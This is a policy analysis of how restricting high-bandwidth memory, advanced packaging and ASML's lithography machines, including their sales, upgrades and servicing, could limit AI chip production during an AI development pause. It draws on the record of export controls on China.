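Suppose there is enough logic for 110 chips, enough memory for 100 and enough packaging for 120. Chipmakers can then produce 100 chips. Cutting packaging by 10 per cent leaves enough for 108, so production stays at 100. Cutting memory by 10 per cent reduces production to 90. In a shortage like that of 2026, even a small limit on memory or logic would reduce production. During a pause, demand might fall and leave spare capacity in all three, and the same limit might then have no effect.

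### Checking compliance and closing alternatives

The small number of sites makes most of these limits fairly easy to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes tracking new production as much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), this concentration could let governments either halt production or track each new chip from the fab to a controlled data centre.

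Inspectors would have to check different things at each step. An EUV machine is enormous and needs regular service, so it would be hard to hide, but knowing its location reveals little about what it prints. HBM is made in the same kind of fab as ordinary memory, so inspectors would have to watch the lines where companies stack the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could already monitor fabs and restrict equipment, while full control of production, modeled on the rules for making medicines, would take somewhat longer to set up.

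TSMC would be easier to replace in advanced packaging than its 90 per cent share suggests. ASE's subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor have done this work when TSMC was short of capacity, and Intel has its own method, which Google and Amazon are starting to use. A limit on TSMC alone would lead customers to order more from the other three. Taiwan and the United States could together restrict all four companies, though some of Amkor's factories are in other countries.

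Designers could also try to do without the restricted parts. PauseAI mentions Groq, whose AI chips used 14-nanometre technology, which is several generations old. Groq's design keeps data in memory on the processor itself and needs no HBM. Such chips run models quickly but hold too little data to be practical for training the largest ones. A ban on HBM would therefore probably limit training more than inference, as supporters of a pause want.

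### Precise limits and lasting ones

A limit on lithography machines would affect phone processors as well as AI chips, but a fab's owner knows which designs the fab is making. A government could order TSMC to stop producing AI processors and let it continue making everything else, which would make a limit on logic wafers as precise as one on HBM. AI chips are easy to recognise from their large amounts of fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise predicts that monitoring AI chip production would have little effect on other products. However, inspectors would need access to working fabs.

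High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the best single input to restrict for a quick effect. Three companies make nearly all of it, it goes almost entirely into AI chips, and restricting it would start to reduce production of those chips within months. Restricting packaging would work about as quickly, but AI companies have more ways around it. ASML has fewer competitors than the suppliers of either HBM or packaging, and is harder to replace.

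But a limit that takes effect quickly, such as a ban on HBM, can also end quickly. If the ban collapsed, memory companies would still have their fabs and machines and could be shipping again within months. If governments had also limited machine sales, the industry would be smaller by then. *An International Agreement* raises a similar concern about chipmaking capacity, which can keep producing chips for many years. A country could join an agreement, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

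## What would stopping ASML's machines do, and how soon?

A ban on new EUV machines would barely change chip production in its first year, because fabs would still be starting up machines delivered earlier. After that, output would grow more slowly, but it would not fall unless a government also stopped ASML from servicing the machines that fabs already own.

### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

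k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer, and k depends on the manufacturing process but can't go below 0.25. DUV immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, so a single exposure can't print anything finer than about 36 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 for the company's standard EUV machines, which print features of 13 nanometres.

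Light of that wavelength is hard to make. The machine fires lasers at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, turning each drop into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, and more mirrors direct it to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs some of the light, so only a fraction reaches the wafer. According to Heise's *EUV Lithography*, tin splashing inside the machine was one reason EUV took years to become ready for mass production.

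A competitor would have to reproduce the light source and Zeiss's mirrors, and fit them into a working machine. An EUV machine has 100,000 components and weighs 180 tons, according to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Tom's Hardware). The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither sells an EUV machine.

### Output and installed base

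A standard EUV machine costs about $200 million. ASML also sells a $400 million version with a wider aperture, called High-NA, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it in mass production until about 2030. The figures below are for standard machines.

| Year | EUV machines | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | Planned |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110, perhaps a dozen more | Under study |

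The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) announced a 30 per cent increase for 2027 and said it was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. It has the same plans for DUV immersion machines, of which it can make about 130 in 2026. The figure of a dozen extra EUV machines comes from Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

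Even so, ASML (2026) said in October that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. The increases so far need no new clean rooms, according to a transcript of its July investor call (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Larger increases may have to wait for a second Dutch campus, whose first phase ASML expects to finish in 2029 (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026).

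In June, Bloomberg obtained an ASML document that listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired. If about 35 more arrive in the second half of 2026, roughly 350 will be working in January 2027. Two more years of planned deliveries would raise the total to about 545.

EUV machines may not be what limits chip production. Han Dieperink, whose firm owns ASML shares, told Khaleej Times that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion. If TSMC runs short of clean-room space first, a halt to machine sales would initially reduce its output by less than the missing machines could have produced.

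### Stopping new machines

ASML's customers wait more than a year between ordering a machine and receiving it, but a halt to shipments could take effect sooner because it could block machines that are already finished. The effect on chip supply would come later. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, chips from a new production line take over a year to reach shops, so machines that ASML delivered in December 2026 would still be adding to chip output around the start of 2028.

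The next table assumes that governments stop all new EUV machines in January 2027, that each machine starts contributing exactly a year after delivery, and that none are retired.

| End of year | Machines contributing without a halt | With a halt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 350 | 350 | None |
| 2028 | 435 | 350 | −20% |
| 2029 | 545 | 350 | −36% |

Over a three-year pause that began on the same day, the halt would remove only about 15 per cent of the industry's total EUV capacity. This estimate assumes all machines are equally fast, but new ones are faster. If each new machine did 40 per cent more work than the average old one, the loss would be about 20 per cent.

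The stock of AI chips would roughly triple in three years even if production stopped growing on the first day, so a halt that lets production grow for another year can't by itself prevent a large overhang.

If governments stopped shipments a year before the pause, the 20 per cent shortfall would appear by the end of the pause's first year instead of its second. Chipmakers that saw a halt coming would want their machines sooner, but few could get one early because ASML already can't keep up with its orders.

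### Moving wafers from phones to AI

Fabs can also make more AI chips with their existing machines by making fewer chips for other products. To do this, a fab loads the masks that carry the AI chip's pattern and starts new wafers. The finished AI chips would ship about four months later, long before a halt to machine sales had any effect.

If AI chips use a share s of the available wafers, giving them all the wafers would multiply their output by 1 ÷ s. The next table shows this multiplier for the share Epoch AI estimated for 2025 and the shares Chiam and colleagues forecast for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines.

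| Wafers | AI's share | Output if AI took them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre logic, 2025 | 12% | 8.3× |
| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7× |
| TSMC 3-nanometre logic, 2027 | 86% | 1.2× |

The two lower rows apply to the lines that make the newest AI chips. Designers could still order more chips from the 5-nanometre lines, where TSMC made the H100, but each wafer would provide less computing power. If AI's share of the 3- to 5-nanometre range has doubled since 2025, to 24 per cent, it could still rise about fourfold. So less capacity could be reallocated to AI than the 2025 figure suggests, and most of it is on older lines.

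AI companies could still cancel out the effect of a halt by buying a larger share of the remaining wafers. By the end of 2029, the halt in the example leaves 64 per cent of the planned EUV capacity. If AI companies had expected to use 40 per cent of the original plan, they could get all the wafers they had expected by taking 62.5 per cent of what remained. Phone and computer makers would lose about 60 per cent of theirs. Existing contracts might slow this shift, but AI companies have so far been willing to pay more.

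Memory would probably run short before logic did. AI chips already use nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so making much more of it would require manufacturers to convert lines that make ordinary memory. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast that data centres will account for 70 per cent of demand for all memory chips in 2026. Even if data centres took the other 30 per cent, their supply would rise by only 43 per cent.

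Memory companies would normally respond by expanding, which requires lithography machines. These companies accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A halt to machine sales might therefore limit AI chips mainly by limiting memory, especially if it also covered DUV immersion machines. The Netherlands could halt sales of ASML's immersion machines, but Japan would have to halt sales of Nikon's.

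### Stopping upgrades

ASML also makes existing machines faster. The number of finished wafers a fab can make depends on

machines × wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ EUV exposures per finished wafer,

so an upgrade that raises the second term adds capacity without a new machine or more floor space. The model that ASML mostly sold in 2025, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour where its predecessor managed 160, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Tom's Hardware gives 230 for the current version and 260 for the model due in early 2027.

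*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says that ASML upgraded a significant number of machines in customers' fabs during 2025. If ASML could add 60 wafers an hour to each of 100 older machines, the extra capacity would equal that of 27 new ones, almost a third of its planned output for 2027, though not every upgrade adds that much. Strong sales of upgrades helped raise ASML's income from service and upgrades to €3.3 billion in the third quarter. If governments banned only new machines, ASML could shift more of its staff and factory space to upgrading old ones.

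A ban on upgrades would affect AI chip shipments sooner than a ban on new machines. An upgraded machine processes more wafers as soon as it is running again, so cancelling the upgrade would reduce growth in shipments about four months later. As with a ban on new machines, existing output would not fall.

Regulators would need to distinguish upgrades from repairs, which is hard when a replacement part is better than the one that failed, or when a software update both fixes a fault and makes the machine faster. A limit on each machine's wafers per hour might be easier to enforce than a list of forbidden parts. The ASML document that Bloomberg obtained describes EUV machines as constantly communicating with the company, so ASML may already have much of the information an inspector would want.

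### Stopping service and spare parts

EUV machines wear out quickly without maintenance. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Fred Chen's forum summary of a conference talk, reports that the collector mirror lost 10 per cent of its performance after 200 billion laser pulses, which takes about 46 days at 50,000 pulses a second. If the mirror kept losing a tenth of its remaining performance every 46 days, it would be down to about 66 per cent after six months and 44 per cent after a year.

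Production would fall more slowly than that at first, because a machine also spends time loading and aligning wafers, which takes just as long in dimmer light. But a single broken part could stop a machine altogether. The mirror figure is five years old and second-hand, and ASML has probably improved the mirror since.

Replacing a collector takes less than eight hours if a spare is available, according to slides ASML presented in 2019. The slides also describe a system that refills the tin while the machine is running. At the 2021 rate of wear, a fab with four spare collectors for each machine could keep its mirrors fresh for an extra six months if its own engineers could fit them.

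The size of those stocks is therefore the main uncertainty. ASML's *Customer support* states that the company keeps spare parts close to customers' machines and meets more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours. A halt that stopped parts only at the Dutch border would leave those local stores available. A fab that had warning could also build up its own supply, and later it could strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

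In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* predicted that older DUV machines might become unusable by 2025 without service and parts. EUV machines are more complicated, so they would probably not last longer, but a prediction about DUV machines is weak evidence about EUV machines.

| What governments stop | Delay before chip shipments respond | Effect |
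|---|---|---|
| New machines | Over a year | Growth slows |
| Upgrades | About four months | Growth slows, by less |
| Service and spare parts | About four months, plus the time that spare parts last | Output falls |

AI chip production might not fall until well after the first machines failed. With fewer working machines, fabs would have to choose between customers, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers, as they could under a halt to sales. But a service ban would keep reducing capacity until there was too little to reallocate. A government that wanted a smaller, steadier fall could ration parts instead of cutting them off.

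### Could ASML switch the machines off?

Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of those people said that when the Dutch government met ASML to discuss the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

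Others repeated the claim with more certainty. A day or so later, the headline of The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) said that ASML "could reportedly brick its machines". PauseAI now states as fact that the machines have remote kill switches, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built".

ASML has confirmed much less. It declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register, but said that its machines, like most equipment in a chip factory, need a lot of maintenance. The constant communication described in its internal document would help ASML notice that something was wrong with a machine, but that is different from being able to stop it. No public account explains how a remote shutdown would work, whether it would damage the machine, or whether a customer could prevent it by disconnecting the machine first.

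A switch built for an invasion might also be of little use in a pause. TSMC would presumably want its machines disabled during an invasion, but a chipmaker that opposed a pause would want to keep them running and would probably have months of political debate in which to cut their remote connection. Remote disabling makes more sense as a possible way to enforce an agreement that chipmakers have already accepted.

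### Who could order a halt?

The Dutch government has the most direct power over new machines. Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States accounted for 99 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so nearly every machine has to leave the European Union. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool China after report US concern*) that its controls rest on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and on "additional national measures". Any equipment, component or technology listed under those rules needs a licence.

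CSIS, by contrast, argues that the Netherlands can't impose controls on its own beyond those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries about dual-use goods. This seems to conflict with the ministry's statement and with CSIS's own statement that EU member states can still develop and enforce their own export controls. The disagreement matters little for EUV machines, which Wassenaar already covers, but more for DUV machines. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that the Netherlands has restricted DUV machines since September 2023 under an agreement with the United States and Japan.

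A licence also offers a customer limited protection. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* records that the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence for sales to China. In principle, the government could also withdraw a licence for machines that TSMC has ordered.

The United States can restrict ASML's machines because they rely on American parts and technology, including the EUV light sources that ASML's subsidiary makes in California. US rules already cover some foreign-made DUV machines and their servicing. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said of certain restricted machines in China, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*).

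The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. According to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*, the bill would first have the US government negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan. If talks failed, the government would have to use its export rules and its control over critical components to restrict more foreign-made machines and their maintenance. The bill targets China, but it shows how Washington could pressure ASML without Dutch consent.

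It is much less clear whether any of these powers would support a halt that applied to allies. A Dutch licence requirement covers a type of equipment, so officials could in theory refuse a machine bound for Taiwan, but they would need lawful grounds. Governments have mostly used these rules to keep technology from a rival's military, which is quite a different reason from the concern that TSMC's customers might train dangerous AI. ASML or a chipmaker could challenge a refusal in court. A new Dutch law, or a treaty among the chipmaking countries, would give a halt a firmer legal basis.

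American export rules also wouldn't stop ASML from sending a machine to an Intel fab in the United States, because that is an import, so the US government would need other legislation to block it. To stop servicing, governments would also have to restrict engineers and parts that are already in Taiwan or South Korea. Those two countries could order their own fabs to refuse upgrades or shut machines down, which would be simpler than extending Dutch law to cover them.

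A halt would be much harder politically than the existing controls. EUV machines brought ASML €4.1 billion in the third quarter, about 35 per cent of its sales. CSIS describes the Dutch as sensitive about their sovereignty, and warns that the American office responsible for export controls has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. A worldwide halt would need more cooperation than those deals did, from the countries that buy the machines as well as those that make them.

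### Starting again

How quickly production recovered would depend on what ASML did during the halt. If governments banned shipments but let it keep building, finished machines could pile up in warehouses, much as AI chips can under a training cap. ASML could probably afford to build and store a year's output of 85 machines, which would cost it very roughly $7 billion at its usual profit margin. It had €12.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Customers' down payments, which Dassen has called "enough to hurt" anyone who cancels, would also help.

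If ASML stopped building machines as well as shipping them, the halt would take longer to reverse, because ASML would have to rehire workers and get many of its suppliers producing again. Its plans for 2026 to 2028 suggest that it can expand capacity by about 30 per cent a year when demand is very strong. At that rate, it would need two years to go from 65 machines a year to 110, or between four and five years if the halt had cut its capacity in half.

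ASML's income during a halt would affect how much of that capacity survived. If governments banned only new EUV machines, the company could still sell DUV machines, service and upgrades, which together made up almost two thirds of its third-quarter revenue. If they stopped those sales too, ASML would have little money to pay staff or support suppliers, and would probably need subsidies to be able to resume EUV production later.

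Research could offset some of the delay. Heise reports that ASML tested a 1,000-watt light source in San Diego in 2025, four times as powerful as the ones customers were using in 2021. More light lets a machine expose wafers faster. After a long halt that didn't cover research, ASML could ship much better machines than before.

Changes in ASML's machine shipments affect chip output only after a delay. If shipments resumed on the day a three-year pause ended, new production lines would add nothing to chip output for over a year. By then, developers might have finished a burst of catch-up scaling, since they could plausibly make their first large jump within seven to 13 months using chips they already had. Halting machine sales would make that jump somewhat smaller, because fewer chips would be available, and would slow the growth that followed.

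If the pause lasted one year, nearly all the benefit of a halt would come after the pause ended. A halt during 2027 would barely change the stock of chips in January 2028, but by the end of 2028 about 20 per cent less EUV capacity would be producing chips than under ASML's current plans. That would restrain growth just as developers began to scale up again. A ban on service would restrain it much less if repairs were quick, because fabs would still own all their machines and could have them running again within months.

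## How long would the chokepoint last? Evidence from the controls on China

The controls that keep ASML's best machines, its EUV machines, out of China are the closest thing to a test of an equipment halt. The chokepoint has held for EUV. There is no public proof that an EUV machine has ever reached China, and ASML denies an American report that one did. After seven years of controls, China's leading AI chip company, Huawei, produces at most a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The chokepoint has held much less well for the previous generation of machines. Chinese fabs make advanced chips on older ASML machines that they mostly bought legally, and a Chinese company has begun to build substitutes for them.

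### From one blocked sale to the MATCH Act

In 2019 ASML was about to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale itself, so Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

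Chinese chipmakers switched to DUV immersion machines, which no government had yet restricted, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Governments then took years to catch up:

| Date | Measure | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands stops the first EUV sale | All DUV machines |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts American tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Dutch and Japanese tools |
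| January 2023 | The three governments informally agree to restrict some lithography machines | Everything, until each country changes its own rules |
| September 2023 | Dutch licences for the best DUV immersion machines | Older immersion models |
| September 2024 | Dutch licences for two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Buyers that can still get a licence; servicing |
| December 2024 | American rule on more tools, and on software that adapts DUV machines for advanced chips | Machines already in China |
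| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act | Not yet law |

The MATCH Act would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, that could almost never get a licence for equipment, spare parts or technical support, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. These restrictions would automatically cover any new subsidiary of the five, whereas American officials now have to assess each affiliate separately. Allies would have time to adopt similar rules before the United States applied its own to their machines. The Senate's version gives them 150 days and the House's 240, with some room for delay.

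In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. They had also softened the bill, replacing an outright ban on foreign companies servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. The Dutch government and the European Commission still want Congress to drop the bill.

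The allies have disagreed for years over servicing China's chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service it. How much ending this service would hurt the fabs is disputed. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (December 2025) cited an industry expert who said that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. It concluded that without this maintenance, China's DUV fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year.

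ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* doubts that the fabs would stop without ASML's service. ASML hires most of its service engineers for China locally, so the fabs could hire them at higher pay to do the same work. Parts would be harder to replace. For example, the laser that produces a DUV machine's light wears out, and it comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute. Cutting off ASML's service is the measure that would reduce existing output, but no government has yet done so completely in China, so the controls don't show how well it would work.

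### Advanced chips from older machines

A DUV immersion machine can print features down to about 36 nanometres in a single exposure. To print finer ones, a fab splits the pattern of one layer over several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second set of lines must land within a few nanometres of its intended position.

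A more elaborate version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, starts with a single printed line. The fab deposits a thin film on both sides of the line and then removes the line, leaving two narrower ones. Repeating this gives four. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines to length. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier has patented such a method for 5-nanometre-class chips, and that repeated exposures tend to cause alignment errors, which lead to more defects.

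*The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) estimates that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them, which adds 12 to 36 exposures. If 30 extra exposures each spoiled 2 per cent of the chips that were still good, a yield of 80 per cent would fall to 80 × 0.98³⁰, or about 44 per cent. The real yield seems to be close to that. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times) gives an industry estimate of about 40 per cent, against a usual 80.

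SMIC does worse at the next generation, 5 nanometres. AEI estimates that its process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent, while TrendForce puts the yield at 33 per cent. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80 per cent, each working chip costs SMIC between three and six times as much. A company that could buy from TSMC would not pay that, but Huawei can't buy from TSMC and has government support.

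SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, four years after TSMC began making them, but it has had trouble making more advanced ones. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that with their current tools, "They are not able to shrink any more".

### Buying ahead of the rules

AEI calculates that slow Dutch rule-making gave Chinese firms about two years to stock up. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. They bought about 90 of the 129 DUV immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024, or 70 per cent.

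By one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If so, over half of them arrived after the Dutch began requiring licences for the best models. Other counts are lower, possibly because they cover different types of machine or different years. Some of this buying would have happened without the controls, because China also needs DUV machines to make 28-nanometre chips for cars and household electronics, and it makes about two thirds of the world's supply of those chips.

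By a rough calculation, the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support nearly three times SMIC's entire estimated 2026 capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips, though most of them probably make ordinary chips today. AEI puts the theoretical limit of one such machine at 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 could perform about 216 million. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about two million wafers a year if the machines never stopped. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for these advanced chips will be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year.

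Stockpiled machines are also more useful than stockpiled chips, because they can be used to make more chips for years. CNAS thinks a DUV machine could work for up to 30 years with ASML's maintenance. If a sales ban comes after the buyer has stockpiled machines and still allows servicing, it mostly limits how fast the buyer can expand.

### What China can make now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It rates Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of the chip higher, between the H100 and its successor, the H200, but says that nobody can verify one of the comparisons behind such ratings. Even on the higher rating, Huawei's best chip is roughly level with one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei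 to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Earlier shipment figures overstated what Chinese fabs could make. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025, but AEI says most of them used silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million pieces of processor silicon, and it will depend much more on SMIC as its TSMC stock runs out.

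The ban on EUV explains only part of this shortfall. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch names high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. The lack of EUV probably explains why each chip is slow and expensive, while the shortage of memory explains why there are so few. A moratorium that relied on lithography controls alone would probably not produce a shortfall like China's.

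Chip imports can also outweigh the effect of the equipment controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Trump administration has allowed some H200 sales, although Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip to China.

### China's own lithography machines

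*China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) summarises a December 2025 Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its builders, who include former ASML engineers, used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

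CNAS took 2030 as the earliest date for commercial use and warned that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. The evidence since then mostly suggests a later date. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, and its staff said series production was three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and the company lists an output of just over 15 watts for its low-power model, compared with the about 250 watts that ASML's customers were using in 2021.

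In *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*, Tom's Hardware goes further and doubts that China is close to assembling even a prototype of the whole machine. This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account, but part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a prototype. A machine that exposes a test wafer is much simpler than one that positions wafers to within about a nanometre all day.

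Forecasts differ by a decade:

| Forecaster | DUV immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Advanced lithography by 2030, type not specified | The same |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese-made by 2030 | Not yet commercial in 2030 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | Volume production in 2–5 years | Unlikely within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |

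TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the UBS view. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) bases its dates on how long ASML took. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them 13 years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 matches ASML's 2006 machines, the same interval would put Chinese commercial production in 2038. UBS thinks China is closer to where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. That was 15 years before commercial production, so counting from 2026 gives 2041.

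China could be faster than ASML was, because it knows the technology works, employs people who built it and has ample state money. It could also be slower, since ASML had Zeiss's mirrors and chipmakers that tested machines with it for years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography and never mastered EUV. ASML's history alone is weak evidence for a specific date, but it makes large-scale production by 2030 look very unlikely.

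Chinese DUV machines will matter sooner. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun series production of immersion machines and plans to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, which summarises a report in The Information. Some critical parts still come from Japan. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) also gives five machines a year for China, against ASML's 130. Even 20 machines would be less than a quarter of the number Chinese fabs bought from ASML in 2024. The new machines are also slower and need many months of testing before a fab can rely on them.

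### Do controls preserve a lead or create a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in output and to SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nanometres. CNAS rejects the charge that controls push China to build its own machines. It says "that ship has sailed", because Beijing has wanted its own chip industry for over a decade and will pursue it whatever ASML is allowed to sell. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the country's few experienced lithography engineers would have to keep them running and would have less time to design new ones.

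Opponents of the controls can point to the growth of China's own toolmakers. Domestic companies made less than 10 per cent of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and more than 25 per cent in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate in the Hindustan Times. CSIS notes that in December 2025 China began requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. When a government forbids a foreign sale, the customer has to help a Chinese toolmaker improve instead. ASML also loses revenue that would help pay for its research. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

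A service ban might even give a Chinese rival ASML's designs. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that ASML's abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

The rise in domestic sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it is probably in etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies were already competitive. In lithography, CSIS says that domestic production covers only about 1 per cent of China's needs after seven years of the strictest control in the industry. If denial alone could create a rival quickly, it should have done so there. Still, the Shenzhen project belongs to a six-year national programme that would have started at about the time ASML's first sale fell through, and the controls may well have made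 that programme larger and more urgent.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose, using invented dates, that China would have built its own EUV machines by 2045 without controls and will do so by 2037 with them. The controls then deny China EUV for 18 years but end ASML's monopoly eight years earlier. A moratorium that began in 2030 would be unaffected, since ASML would still be the only supplier. One that began in 2040 would face a second supplier that might not otherwise have existed. Nobody knows how much the controls have actually sped China up, but a government that expects to need the chokepoint far in the future has more reason to hesitate before using it against one rival now.

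### From one rival to everyone

A moratorium would close one of China's main routes around the controls. Sponsors of the MATCH Act say that Chinese firms buy through front companies and third countries. This works because many buyers may lawfully own the same machines. If nobody could buy a new EUV machine, a front company could no longer pose as a lawful buyer. Used machines and parts would still be a problem, as the Shenzhen laboratory's purchases show, so a halt would have to cover second-hand sales too.

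Servicing would also be easier to control. A Chinese engineer who leaves ASML can keep repairing machines for SMIC with the Chinese government's encouragement. If Taiwan and South Korea joined a moratorium, they could forbid the same work in their own fabs.

Advance buying of machines might do less damage to a moratorium than it did to the controls on China. Chinese firms could buy ahead in 2023 and 2024 because ASML could supply them, but ASML can't keep up with its present orders for EUV machines. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might also secretly stockpile finished chips to keep some unmonitored AI capability after the ban takes effect.

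Any chipmaker could take the DUV route, not just those in China. TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, a year before EUV entered commercial production. If governments halted only EUV machines, chipmakers could expand with DUV machines and accept lower yields. The extra cost would discourage many of them, but China's experience suggests that it wouldn't stop a company backed by a determined government.

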